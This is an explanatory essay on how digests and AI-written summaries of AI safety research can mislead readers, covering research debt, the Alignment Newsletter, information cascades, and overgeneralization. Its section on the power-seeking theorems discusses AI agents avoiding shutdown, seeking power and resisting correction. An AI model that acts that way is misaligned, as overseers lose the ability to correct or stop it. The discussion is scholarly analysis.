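# The Risk of Secondhand Understanding from AI Safety Summaries and Digests

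## Why do AI safety researchers rely on summaries and distillations?

AI safety researchers publish more preprints, company reports and forum posts than anyone can read, so many people in and around the field keep up through newsletters, explanatory write-ups and AI-written summaries. Critics say that summaries oversimplify arguments, make readers overconfident, and get cited in place of the work they describe. They consider summaries useful for choosing what to read and for little else. Defenders answer that badly explained research holds the field back, and that a good explanation can teach a reader more than the original paper did.

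There is a similar debate about research outside AI safety. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Zero Click Readership* (2026), which is about academic publishing in general, warns that early-career researchers who rely on AI syntheses may never learn to evaluate a paper critically, because they no longer move between papers and notice where they disagree. Jeff Dean, formerly Google's chief scientist, gives students nearly the opposite advice. *Ex-Google chief scientist tells Gen Z the trick is not to master* (Fore, 2026) quotes him telling them to skim ten papers rather than read one in detail, because each adds a point to their "cloud of what might be possible". However, Dean was talking about papers and abstracts, which the researchers wrote themselves, whereas a newsletter's summaries are written by someone else or by a machine.

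### Originals, digests and distillations

The *original* is the paper, report or post that a summary describes. A *digest* is a regular or on-demand collection of short summaries of new work, written by a person or an AI system. A *distillation* is a reworked explanation meant to make an idea easier to understand, and it may well be longer than the original. (In machine learning, the word also means training one AI model on another's outputs, which is unrelated.) *Secondhand understanding* is a belief, based on someone else's account of a work, about what that work shows or argues.

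Johannes Gasteiger writes *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a current digest of papers selected each month. In *Paper Highlights of October 2026*, Gasteiger (2026) covers work ranging from monitoring at OpenAI to datasets of misaligned behavior, and calls the newsletter's selection "obviously, subjective". In one line of the January issue, Gasteiger reports that adding synthetic documents about well-aligned AI partway through training cut misaligned behavior from 45% to 9%. A reader who stops at that line has a secondhand understanding of the result, without knowing what the researchers counted as misaligned or how they tested for it.

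*The Guardrail*, a free website, does similar work automatically. Each day it collects new papers from the preprint server arXiv and uses a language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, to select those about AI safety, sort them by topic and shorten each abstract to one or two sentences. Its maker found the volume of papers overwhelming and wanted to stop scanning hundreds of abstracts by hand, but concedes that the model's judgment "isn't perfect".

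There are too many papers for a researcher to read them all. According to eleven weekly emails from The Guardrail between January and March 2026, its system reviewed between 664 and 1,352 papers a week, 9,716 in all, and picked ten each time. Someone who read five papers every day would have covered about 4% of them. Much of that literature may not be worth reading. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes another database, whose maker gathered close to 4,000 papers and judged most of them not substantive. But readers need some account of what the papers contain to know which ones to skip.

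Other digests serve people who would never read the originals. In *AISN #86*, an issue of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) say that readers need no technical background.

### Research debt

Researchers want summaries because there is so much to read, but the stronger defense of explanatory work is based on the quality of the originals. *Research Debt* (Olah and Carter, 2017) is the best-known statement of this defense. It compares learning a field to climbing a mountain that earlier researchers have piled up. Newcomers expect the climb to be hard and take pride in finishing it, but Olah and Carter think much of the difficulty is unnecessary, because someone could have built a staircase. They take the idea of debt from programming, where "technical debt" refers to writing software in a way that is quick now but makes later work harder.

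LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers post, reproduces the essay's list of four forms of research debt. The first is poor exposition, meaning that many important ideas have no good explanation. The second is undigested ideas, which start out rough and become far easier once somebody finds the right analogies and language for them. The third is bad abstractions and notation, which persist because a field tends to keep its first formalism even when a better one is available. The fourth is noise, meaning that there are too many papers and no easy way to filter or summarize them. Olah and Carter think noise is the main way that experts experience research debt.

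The advice to read the original paper works least well for undigested ideas. Olah and Carter observe that some people hold a much more developed version of an idea than anyone has published, often because journals do not usually accept that kind of writing. In these cases, the paper records an early stage of the idea, and even a careful reader can learn less from it than they would from a later explanation.

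The quantitative part of the argument concerns *interpretive labor*, the effort of getting an idea across, which the explainer and the audience divide between them. If one person spends effort a explaining an idea to N readers, and each reader then needs effort b to understand it, the total is a + bN. More work on the explanation raises a but, if the work is any good, lowers b for all N readers. Ten extra hours of writing for 100 readers break even once they save each reader six minutes. In Olah's own example, more than 100,000 people read his average blog post, so saving each of them one second saves 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, which the essay rounds up to 30.

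Olah and Carter consider a group of N researchers who are all trying to understand one another. Each member writes one explanation and reads everybody else's, so the effort per person is roughly a + bN, where a is the effort of writing an explanation and b is the effort of reading one. The group's total reading therefore grows with the square of its size, and a field of 200 has about four times as much reading to do as a field of 100. At some point nobody can keep up, so people specialize to cope. The field fragments sooner if its papers are hard to read.

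Olah and Carter support these claims with a model and their own experience, not measurements. Their model also assumes that readers gain the same understanding from a summary as from the original. If a summary reduces the reader's effort, b, by dropping half of the argument, it hasn't made the argument easier to understand, because the reader learns only part of it. Errors in a popular explanation are also multiplied by the number of readers, just as the time saved is.

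### What good explanation requires

Olah and Carter defend only some kinds of summary. They warn against treating explanation as a layer of polish, because a good explanation often transforms the idea and can take as much effort and deep understanding as the original discovery. A field therefore cannot leave the work to a single textbook writer, whose energy is "spread too thin to polish every idea from scratch", or to "less skilled non-experts".

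A weekly digest meets few of these conditions. Its writer may have the expertise, but someone who covers many papers to a deadline is in the same position as the lone textbook author, and a paragraph that restates a finding leaves the idea in its original form. A digest can reduce noise, however. Olah and Carter complain that for many papers a researcher wants one simple sentence and has to struggle to extract it. Gasteiger's newsletter, like the Alignment Newsletter before it, supplies that sentence, which is useful but falls well short of what the essay means by distillation.

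AI-written summaries are harder to classify, because a rule against unskilled explainers no longer excludes all AI systems. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem that had been open for more than a century. Anthropic then used Claude to cut the proof from 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, to 76,000. A shorter proof isn't necessarily clearer, but it is difficult to argue that systems like this lack the technical skill to rework an idea.

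The Guardrail's model only condenses the abstract, so the summary can't convey more understanding than the abstract does, and the model may add mistakes. A typical line in a recent email from The Guardrail credits a paper with a "novel method" for detecting AI-generated text that is robust to generators it has not seen. The researchers would like readers to believe this, and it may be true, but the summary repeats the claim without digesting the research. An AI system that worked through the whole paper, tried out new examples and tested its explanation on readers would come closer to the essay's standard.

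### What happened to *Distill*

The essay appeared in *Distill*, an online machine learning journal that Olah, Carter and others founded so that explanatory work would count as real publication. The journal did well for a while. Distill (2018), an editorial update, lists 12 papers, more than a million unique readers and an average of 23 citations per paper. The update also contains some evidence that explaining an idea can transform it. While building interactive diagrams for his article on momentum, a standard technique for speeding up the training of models, Gabriel Goh found gaps in his own thinking about how momentum changes the mathematics of the problem.

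The same update reports that editors, all of them volunteers with research jobs, were spending 20 to 80 hours mentoring each article's authors. Distill (2021) announced a one-year hiatus starting that July, which the editors might extend indefinitely, and gave burnout as a main reason. The editors had spent 50 hours or more on some early articles, about as long as it takes to write a short article themselves.

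The editors had also lost faith in their plan, which was that a journal would bring explainers academic credit and so lead more people to write explanations. After four years they concluded that open-minded institutions took good articles seriously wherever they appeared, and that conservative ones were not swayed by the journal. They now thought the main obstacle was the effort of writing explanations and the rare combination of scientific and design skill it required.

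By Olah and Carter's calculation, those hours were probably worthwhile, since fifty hours of editing spread over 100,000 readers comes to 1.8 seconds each. But the calculation totals everyone's time without accounting for who does the work. At *Distill*, a handful of volunteers did the explaining and strangers received nearly all of the time savings. Under that arrangement, a field can keep getting less explanation than would be worthwhile for everyone. Olah and Carter partly recognized this in 2017, when they wrote that most good researchers do not find it worthwhile to divert energy from results.

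### Distillation in AI safety

Less than a year after the hiatus, the idea came up again in AI alignment, the part of AI safety concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. John Wentworth (2022), an alignment researcher, wrote in *Call For Distillers* that many technical alignment researchers are "bad-to-mediocre" at making their results intelligible to others. He gave his own work as an example. Once he had the rough math for a post on a mathematical definition of abstraction, he took about two months to explain it, and he was still not satisfied with the explanation.

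Wentworth proposed that people specialize in distillation. An independent distiller would take published work and explain its motivation, invent new examples and find the core intuition behind the math. He gave the example of Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. An adjunct distiller would work alongside one researcher or a small team and write up their thinking as it developed, as Mark Xu had done with Evan Hubinger and Paul Christiano. Both kinds need to be able to come up with intuitive examples while reading a mathematical argument, which takes experience. Some researchers who replied doubted that distillation is separate from research, because a person who works through a paper in order to teach it may discover that the paper is wrong.

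A student group at the University of California, Berkeley, responded that month with a distillation contest, which offered prizes of up to $2,500 and received 48 entries. The organizer judged its success largely by the people it drew into AI safety. Separately, *USD20k in bounties for AI safety public materials* offered up to ten prizes of $2,000 for explainers accessible to people who had never read a technical paper on the subject. *Announcing the Distillation for Alignment Practicum (DAP)* (2022) invited applications for a six-week course in groups of three or four. Participants would spend the first two weeks working out what makes a distillation helpful, which the organizers admitted they were unsure about themselves.

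A later commenter on *Call For Distillers* wrote that some of the distillations from this wave were great, but many were "kinda meh", to the point that the word "distillation" in a title had become off-putting. Writing a distillation is a natural way to learn a subject, so many of the writers were learners who did not yet have the skill. The commenter also pointed out that Wentworth had called for distillers, not distillations, and that contests and training programs do not automatically produce people who make a career of distillation. This is one reader's impression, and nobody has counted how many of the distillations were good. But it fits Olah and Carter's warning about non-experts, and it suggests that a push for more explanation can add to the noise it was supposed to reduce.

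*Distilling Research at Scale* (Oderinwale, 2025), a more recent essay for the Topos Institute, proposes ways to make each explanation less work to produce. It uses the term "cognitive compilers" for tools that translate technical research into accessible forms. Its main example is *Distill*, which Oderinwale notes has no successor. The essay recommends building explanations from parts that other writers can reuse. For instance, every paper that applies a common statistical method could include the same interactive diagram of it. Volunteers would maintain explanations as they maintain Wikipedia, and universities and funders would count distillations as research output.

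Oderinwale acknowledges that reusable parts need a starting stock, which does not exist yet and would take a lot of work to create, and that most papers on alphaXiv, a site for readers' comments on preprints, have no comments. Reuse also works better for a statistical method that many papers apply than for a new argument about how an AI system might deceive its overseers, which may share few parts with earlier work. Oderinwale suggests that projects try to persuade funders by recording how much an explanation improves readers' comprehension. *Distill*'s 2018 update had reported readers, page views and citations, none of which measures whether anyone understood the articles better.

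## Should a digest help readers choose papers or replace them?

Rohin Shah started the Alignment Newsletter in 2018, while a PhD student at Berkeley, to help AI safety researchers decide what to read. Within a year, he was writing some of the summaries so that researchers would not need to read the original. The newsletter had more than 2,600 subscribers by May 2022, according to the EA Forum's *Alignment Newsletter* page, but it seems to have stopped soon afterwards. The latest episode listed for its audio version, the *Alignment Newsletter Podcast*, covers issue 173 and dates from July 2022. In a late issue, Shah apologized for a long gap and said he was a bit tired of writing the newsletter, much as the editors of *Distill* had tired of editing. He also published readership figures and wrote frankly about his doubts.

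### Advertisements and explanations

The newsletter grew out of a seminar at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), Shah's research group, where someone suggested that members take turns finding new papers for one another. Shah already kept a list of new papers for himself, so he volunteered to find them all. He added a quick summary of each paper and said when it was worth reading. The summaries were for *triage*, which means using a summary only to decide whether to read the original. After almost two months he made the emails public, with the same purpose.

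The newsletter's summaries then grew longer, and Shah wrote in *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* (2019) that he did not know exactly why. By then he wanted a long summary to be more useful than a paper's abstract, introduction and conclusion, and to be enough for anyone who did not need to understand the results in depth.

In 2021 Shah distinguished two kinds of summary. An *advertisement* states the problem and the results without really explaining how the researchers got them, mainly to help readers decide whether to read the paper. An *explanation* also conveys the key insights behind the results, with examples and definitions of jargon, so that readers can learn those insights without the paper. By these definitions, the one- and two-sentence summaries in The Guardrail are all advertisements. Shah had moved toward explanations and sometimes gave a whole issue to one topic,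 which brought those issues close to distillation.

He thought his opinions, which he kept separate from the summaries, were probably the newsletter's key feature. He argued that many papers are written to impress, and that even honest researchers write up ideas because they think the ideas are important. An opinion from a researcher who did not do the work can correct for that, and readers will not find one in the original paper.

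Shah kept strong criticism out of the public newsletter and shared it only in a version for CHAI members. He estimated that when he disliked a paper, there was about a 90% chance that he would think better of it after talking to the authors. If so, even an expert who reads the original can judge it too harshly, because the authors have reasons for their approach that they never wrote down. Olah and Carter's undigested ideas, a form of research debt, have the same problem. But public readers got Shah's outside opinion without its harshest parts, so the newsletter corrected for authors' enthusiasm less than it could have.

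### Did the summaries replace reading?

Shah published figures for the email edition in 2019 and 2021. The numbers of people in this table are calculated from his rates, assuming that both rates are shares of all subscribers, which seems to be how he used them.

| | April 2019 | April 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Subscribers | 889 | 2,443 |
| Open rate | just over 50% | 39% |
| People who opened an issue | about 450 | about 950 |
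| Click rate | 10–15% | 4% |
| People who clicked a link | about 90–130 | about 98 |
| Clickers per 100 people who opened | 20–30 | 10 |

The number of people who opened each issue doubled, while the number who clicked through to a paper or post barely changed and may have fallen. This could be because the summaries had become good enough to replace the papers. Shah suggested that readers might feel less need to click now that he explained more.

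He had other explanations too. Each issue covered fewer items than before, so it had fewer chances to interest a reader. Some subscribers had probably lost interest and either stopped opening the emails or closed them immediately. He had not publicized the newsletter, and he guessed that publicity raises open rates by bringing in new subscribers, who open more of the emails. In 2019 he had also suggested that the most interested people subscribe first, so later subscribers lower the percentages.

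The figures cannot separate these explanations. Successful triage would also reduce clicks, because a reader who learns from a summary that a paper is irrelevant has no reason to open it. Researchers can also click on a paper without reading it, or read it without clicking, perhaps because a colleague had already sent it. The figures also omit everyone who read the newsletter on LessWrong, Twitter or the Alignment Forum. To find out whether the summaries replaced reading, Shah would have needed to know what his subscribers would have read without them. He could have sent a random half only the links, then asked both halves which papers they had read, but he did not run such a test.

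### Did the newsletter save time?

In 2019 each issue took 15 to 20 hours of work, including 2 to 5 hours from two other contributors, Richard Ngo and Dan Hendrycks. If about 450 people opened it, the newsletter had to save each of them two to three minutes to make up for that time. Shah would have read and summarized some of the papers anyway. If we count only the 8 to 10 hours he spent because of the newsletter, it had to save each reader just over a minute.

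This target is low, but the calculation leaves out the time people spend reading the newsletter. Someone who takes 20 minutes to read an issue has to save 22 or 23 minutes elsewhere. Readers also save time only if they would otherwise have read or searched for the papers, and most subscribers probably would not have. Shah thought that researchers in technical safety, strategy and policy could account for at most 100 to 200 of the 889. If only 150 people had any time to save, each would have had to save six to eight minutes.

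Like Olah and Carter's model, the calculation counts everyone's hours equally and ignores what readers learn. Shah estimated that the newsletter had taken him 300 to 400 extra hours in its first year, about as long as he had spent on two research projects combined, including the papers and talks. If a summary leads somebody to spend an afternoon on an important paper, the calculation counts that afternoon as a loss.

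Shah's best guess was that the newsletter was worthwhile, but he thought there was a real chance that it was not. He had little feedback, since people other than one colleague commented on the content only about once every three or four weeks. He thought he was most likely telling readers things they had not known but immediately agreed with, and he suspected that people who agree so readily are not learning much.

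### Illusion of understanding

Shah wrote his newsletter for technical researchers and left much of their jargon unexplained, so he was surprised that so many people outside the field subscribed. He looked up 25 subscribers at random and found it very hard to tell why the ones he did not already know had signed up. One hypothesis he listed was that the newsletter gave people an illusion of understanding, but he found this implausible. He thought it more likely that outsiders understood more than he expected, or at least got a useful gist.

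Some of the replies to the retrospective support him. One reader, who was not seriously involved in AI research, did not understand most of the newsletter in detail and read it to keep a rough view of the field. A college student said they looked up whatever they did not understand. These readers seem to know how much they have missed. But someone with an illusion of understanding would not know to report it, so comments cannot rule the problem out. Testing for it would require experiments that compare readers' confidence with their knowledge.

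### Information cascades

Shah was more worried that the newsletter could make its readers overconfident in the same beliefs. He wrote that nearly everyone in the field read it, so they might all adopt a belief because it had appeared there, and then hold it too confidently because everyone else did. This is an *information cascade*, in which a belief spreads because others hold it, and people mistake their agreement for independent evidence.

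Agreement among readers is weaker evidence when they all rely on the same digest. Suppose a claim about a paper is as likely to be true as false, and a careful reader judges such claims correctly 80% of the time. If one reader calls the claim true, the odds become 4 to 1 in its favor, because readers say this four times as often about true claims (80%) as about false ones (20%). If a second reader works independently and agrees, the odds rise to 16 to 1, a probability of about 94%. But if both readers repeat the verdict of a digest writer who is also right 80% of the time, the odds stay at 4 to 1, or 80%, however many other subscribers repeat it.

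Real readers fall in between. If one person repeats the digest, and another judges the paper independently half the time and otherwise repeats the digest too, their agreement gives odds of 6 to 1 that they are right. But an observer usually cannot tell how much checking anyone did.

A cascade begins when people miscount this evidence and act on it. Imagine a third researcher who reads the paper and concludes that the claim is false, which alone would put the odds at 4 to 1 against. Two colleagues say the claim is true, apparently independently, which is worth 16 to 1 in favor. The combined odds are 4 to 1 in favor, so the researcher assumes they have misread the paper and says nothing. If the researcher had known that both colleagues were repeating one digest, the odds would have been even, and they might have spoken up. The next person to consider the question sees three people who seem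 to agree.

Shah was "not too worried" about this. The newsletter covered so many ideas that he doubted any one of them would spread widely, since some readers would forget it. Only big ideas that he repeated often seemed dangerous to him. His main example was his general opposition to the view of AI safety associated with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, two early writers on the subject, but the view he opposed was still common among researchers. He also doubted that researchers would adopt a big idea just because others believed it, though they might give others' opinions too much weight.

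The example is fairly weak evidence. It shows that one year of the newsletter had not overturned an established view, but the newsletter may still have made some readers overconfident. When a commenter on the EA Forum copy of *Alignment Newsletter One Year Retrospective* suggested that the newsletter might strongly amplify whatever it covered, Shah agreed that this was true among AI safety researchers. They were discussing the spread of dangerous information, but cascades also depend on how many people take their information from one place.

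Shah's policy against strong criticism was partly a safeguard against cascades. If his opinions would shape the views of much of the field, he wanted to summarize positions he disagreed with as well as he could rather than attack a weak version of them. He conceded that holding back some of what he believed made him more likely to give readers a wrong impression. He voiced stronger disagreements elsewhere, including on the Alignment Forum.

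A commenter on the retrospective thought the risk was very low, because readers could easily tell Shah's opinions from those of the papers' authors, and because people in this field are unusually alert to cascades. Shah replied that journalists also keep the two apart, and people still agree with journalists uncritically. He worried mostly about researchers who too easily accept claims outside their own areas. He eventually agreed that cascades were not a major risk, but he was not confident that the protections were enough.

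The same commenter suggested having more people write summaries and opinions, ideally with two contributors giving different opinions of the same paper. The newsletter expanded later that year, when CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019) announced standardized norms for the work and eight active summarizers, who could choose to be paid. More summarizers can cover more papers, but readers still depend on a single judgment if each paper gets only one summary and one opinion. By 2021, more than half of the contributors had stopped writing summaries, and Shah was again producing most of the content.

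By then Shah was also choosing papers partly because they fitted his own understanding of alignment. He said so and warned that the newsletter no longer gave as good an overview of the field. But choosing papers this way weakens his earlier argument that only big, repeated ideas could cause a cascade, because selecting papers that fit one view repeats that view. A subscriber who sees ten papers consistent with it may count them as ten pieces of evidence, even though Shah selected them partly for their fit.

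### Using summaries for triage

People who worry about secondhand understanding often recommend going back to using digests to choose which papers to read, and Shah gave his readers similar advice. In 2019 he asked them to think of him as someone who maintained a giant spreadsheet of papers and happened to email out the changes every week. When they found an interesting new paper, they could look up its summary in the spreadsheet before deciding whether to read the whole thing. They could also use the spreadsheet to start a literature review or search for a concept. In 2021 he suggested that busy people use the database as their main way of reading the newsletter.

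When people use a digest to look up papers, they start from their own question. Researchers with different questions will look up different papers, so they are less likely to absorb the same few claims in the same week.

Shah also warned readers in 2021 not to treat the newsletter as an evaluation of people's work. He chose papers partly by how useful they would be for other researchers to know about, which is different from how useful the work is to the world. Steady progress on a known problem, such as learning from human feedback, could be very important but contain little that other researchers needed to know. A funder or hiring committee that counted appearances in the newsletter would have undervalued that kind of work.

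Readers who use a digest for triage will notice when a summary oversold a paper they opened, but they rarely discover that a paper they skipped was better than its summary suggested. They also form beliefs about the papers they rejected. Someone who reads ten summaries to choose one paper has still read nine claims that they won't check and may later repeat.

Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, mentors newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to understand AI models by studying their internal workings. In September 2025 he advised them to put very little effort into most papers and a great deal into a few. For most papers, he suggested skimming summaries and abstracts, or giving the paper to an AI system and asking it questions. For the few most relevant to their own project, he told them to read the paper itself rather than rely on AI summaries, and to ask an AI system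 about whatever confuses them as they read. They should then write their own summary and be able to say what problem the paper addresses and why it exists.

Nanda does not treat the original paper as a safe source either. He warned that many papers are highly misleading or false, and he told newcomers not to spend months reading before they write any code. He suggested that they practice finding flaws in papers and, ideally, run the experiments themselves. Someone who reads the original carefully learns what the researchers reported, but may still have no good way to tell whether it is true.

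Nanda suggested that readers who worry that an AI system has invented something ask it for supporting quotations and check that they are real, or give its answer to another system to criticize. He often skipped these checks himself because he thought the best models were already quite good, and models have improved a lot since. He also wrote that a point two systems make separately probably isn't invented. This is reasonable for invented details, but two AI systems that summarize the same paper share a source, as two subscribers to one digest do. If its authors overstate their result, both summaries may repeat the overstatement.

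Nanda is more generous about his own summaries. In *An Extremely Opinionated Annotated List of My Favourite Mechanistic Interpretability Papers v2* (Nanda, 2024), he suggests that reading his annotations may be about as good as skimming the papers. This is compatible with his later advice, since he compared the annotations only with skimming and told readers to read deeply in the areas that excited them. The annotations also help with that reading. For one classic paper on transformers, the design behind most language models, he lists the ideas to study closely and says to skip the material on eigenvalues and tensor products, which he thinks offers the least insight for the effort.

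A good annotation can also correct what people have picked up secondhand. In 2024 Anthropic released Golden Gate Claude, a demonstration in which it altered a model's internal activity to make the model fixate on the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic found which activity to alter with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that tries to separate a model's internal activity into meaningful pieces. Nanda saw many people conclude that they needed this tool to steer a model's behavior. In his annotation, he points out that the paper did not show it to be better than simpler methods, or even than writing a different prompt. Someone who skimmed the paper for its main result could easily have missed this.

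But a summary's judgments can go out of date even if its description of the paper is still accurate. In the same list, Nanda called sparse autoencoders one of the most promising tools in the field, but warned that researchers' understanding of them might change substantially within a year or two. By September 2025 he thought they had not transformed the field as he had hoped, and he described small refinements of them as a fad that was nearly over. Shah doubted that in August 2019 he would have endorsed his views on alignment from a year earlier, but the opinions he wrote in 2018 were still in the database that he told busy readers to search.

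## What do summaries leave out or change?

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves theorems about how an agent collects the most reward in a simplified world. Readers can easily reduce these theorems to the slogan "AI systems will seek power". The theorems give the slogan some support, but only under conditions that it omits.

### The power-seeking theorems

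The simplified world is a finite Markov decision process, which has a limited number of states. The agent can see which state it is in, and what happens next depends only on that state and the agent's action. A *reward function* gives each state a reward, and an *optimal policy* is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. To measure the power of a state s, they take V*(s) − R(s), where V*(s) is the most reward the agent could collect starting from s and R(s) is the reward for already being there. They average this over many reward functions and multiply by (1 − γ)/γ, where γ is how much the agent values reward one step later compared with reward now. (The multiplier stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.)

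A small example shows what the theorems count. Suppose an agent must end up permanently in one of three states: switched off, in room A, or in room B. It can reach the rooms only by staying on. There are six ways to assign rewards of 3, 2 and 1 to these states. Being switched off gets the 3 in two of them. In the other four, an agent that seeks the highest long-run average reward does best by avoiding shutdown.

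Turner and colleagues take any reward function and consider every way of reassigning the same rewards to different states. If one action leads to a set of options that contains a copy of the options another action leads to, at least as many of these reassignments favor the first action as favor the second. That is what they mean by "most" reward functions. They do not estimate how often a real developer would choose each reward function.

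| In the paper | In "AI systems will seek power" |
|---|---|
| The agent follows an optimal policy | Any AI system, however developers trained it |
| The world has finitely many states, and the agent can see which one it is in | The real world |
| One choice offers a copy of the other's options, and usually more | No condition on the situation |
| Keeping options open is optimal for most reassignments of the rewards | Every system, whatever its goal |
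| Power is the ability to achieve many goals | Readers may think of power over people |
| Gathering resources at others' expense is a conjecture | Seems to be part of the proof |

Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold more widely, but they write that their results "do not mathematically prove that hypothetical superintelligent AI agents will seek power".

Authors can also make bolder claims in their own short summaries. In the abstract of his PhD thesis, Turner (2022) wrote that his theorems suggest an intelligent agent "would very probably resist correction", because most agents' goals conflict with ours. The theorems do not establish that the goals of real AI systems will conflict with ours. Leaving out the word "optimal" misreports the earlier paper, but it is less misleading about the research as a whole, because the thesis extended the results from optimal agents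 to a wide range of other ways of making decisions.

### A summary that kept the conditions

Rohin Shah covered an early version of this work in issue 78 of the Alignment Newsletter, in December 2019. The accompanying blog post was titled *Seeking Power is Provably Instrumentally Convergent in MDPs*, where "instrumentally convergent" means useful for many goals. A hurried summarizer could have only repeated the title.

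Shah told his readers that optimal agents do not always seek states with high power, and gave a counterexample. Suppose almost every career requires college. Taking a gap year keeps all careers open, including the few that do not require college, so it leads to more power. But a student who already knows which career they want is almost certainly better off going straight to college.

Shah then stated the conditions the proof required of the environment at the time, and illustrated them with tic-tac-toe. In his separate opinion, he warned that real AI systems "won't be perfectly optimal" and will not know the structure of their environment in advance. This took four paragraphs and a short comment, and few digests give a single item that much space. Shah was also unusually well qualified to summarize the paper, since he later became a co-author.

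Even a careful summary can become outdated when the original is revised. Shah described conditions that Turner and colleagues later replaced with broader ones. Turner and colleagues also stated in an early version that optimal, far-sighted agents will usually acquire resources, but in the current version they offer this only as a conjecture.

### What the conditions do not settle

A reader who knows all the conditions may still overestimate how much the theorems prove about real AI systems. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) argues that the theorems do not show that AI systems would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Similarly, an AI system might find power useful without being willing to disempower humanity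 to get it.

Thorstad also argues that the result depends on how we define the states. If we replace the single "switched off" state with a large enough network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, and the agent can never leave that network, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favor entering it. Either developers could use this trick to contain AI systems, or counting states tells us little about what those systems will do.

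*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but suggests that the claim may predict little about agents whose goals we do not know. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

Turner himself has become more critical of the work. He now considers optimal policies a misleading way to think about alignment, and he thinks the first paper wrongly treats reward as a trained system's goal. In his view, reward shapes a system's behavior during training but need not become its goal. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), he worried that some policy proposals in Washington rested on unsound arguments about AI risk. He also wrote that he had misdirected thousands of hours to proving power-seeking theorems, although he remains proud of the paper. A summary that reproduced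 every condition would not have warned readers about the problem he sees, because it lies in how the paper frames the question.

### Overgeneralization in AI-written summaries

The slogan about power-seeking *overgeneralizes*, meaning that it states a result more broadly than the original does. Nobody seems to have measured how often summaries of AI safety research do this, but there is evidence from medicine and general science. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), Peters and Chin-Yee compared 4,900 summaries by 10 AI models with the originals, which were 200 abstracts, half of them medical, and 100 full medical articles.

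They looked for three changes:

- **From a specific group to a general claim.** An abstract reported that a particular weekly dose of the drug dulaglutide beat a placebo at controlling blood sugar over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A model called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients.
- **From past to present tense.** Researchers reported that drinking caffeinated coffee did not cause significantly more of one kind of irregular heartbeat than avoiding caffeine. A model wrote that it does not.
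- **From a description to a recommendation.** An abstract said that the results supported using the Mediterranean diet for certain patients. A model wrote that doctors should consider it a preferred diet, particularly for men.

These changes vary in seriousness. A switch to the present tense may be harmless if the evidence is good, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not assess whether the broader claims were true. They judged summaries against the original texts, which is reasonable when someone has asked only for a summary. Machine learning researchers often describe their findings in the present tense anyway, so in that field the first change probably matters more. A result about one model in one test can easily become a claim about language models in general.

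For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the AI summaries with summaries from *NEJM Journal Watch*, written by medical experts for other experts. The AI summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a broad claim. Their abstract describes this as "nearly five times more likely", which is easy to misread. If 40% of the expert summaries made such a claim, for example, an odds ratio of 4.85 would imply that about 76% of the AI summaries did, just under twice the share.

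The expert summaries did not differ significantly from the articles. This is good evidence that skilled people can summarize research faithfully, and *Journal Watch* is fairly close to what an expert-written AI safety digest tries to be. But earlier studies found that scientists and science reporters often overgeneralize too, so the result does not show that human summarizers are reliable in general.

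Peters and Chin-Yee found that telling the models not to introduce any inaccuracies made the odds of a broad claim 1.9 times as high as with a simple request. The table shows how often four of the newer models made broad claims when summarizing the medical abstracts. Only 20% of the abstracts themselves made such claims.

| Model | Simple request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 93% |
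| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 87% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 24% |

None of the three Claude models differed significantly from the original abstracts in how often they made broad claims. However, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the newest of the three, made broad claims when summarizing 40 of the 100 medical abstracts, twice as many as the abstracts themselves did, and the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

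Peters and Chin-Yee tested the newest models in their study in March 2025, and all the models they tested are now long out of date. The newer models tended to overgeneralize more than the older ones, but this is weak evidence about the models people use at the end of 2026.

### Hedges missing from the abstract

A summarizer may also start from a text that has already lost its qualifications. In Peters and Chin-Yee's sample, 108 of the 200 abstracts made broad claims before any AI model summarized them, including 88 of the 100 from general science journals.

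In *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, Thelwall (2026) used GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, to rate how strongly authors stated their main result in the abstract, discussion and conclusion of about 34,000 articles from eight journals. The model rated each section on a scale from 1 to 10, and Thelwall compared the scores of the roughly 14,000 articles that received all three. In six of the journals, claims were weakest in the discussion. In the humanities and social science journals, they differed little between sections.

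The study used one model's ratings and one publisher's journals. Thelwall did not check the ratings against human judgments, arguing that he didn't need to because the question was how AI systems would interpret the text. Authors are, unsurprisingly, more cautious in the discussion, where they usually explain the weaknesses of their work, but a reader or an AI system that sees only the abstract misses that caution. The Guardrail has this problem because its summaries condense abstracts, so they cannot include a qualification that appears only later in the paper.

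The abstract of *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* is better than most at including qualifications, since it mentions optimal policies, symmetries and "most reward functions". It still omits the warnings that learned policies are rarely optimal and that the results prove nothing about superintelligent AI. Turner and colleagues put those warnings in the conclusion.

### Overstating what earlier papers cover

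More recent evidence comes from researchers using AI systems for a different task, checking whether anyone has already studied their question. Zyskind (2026) took 40 research questions for *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* from papers that a machine learning conference had just accepted. The papers came out after the models' training, and Zyskind excluded them from the models' searches, so the right answer was that each question was still open.

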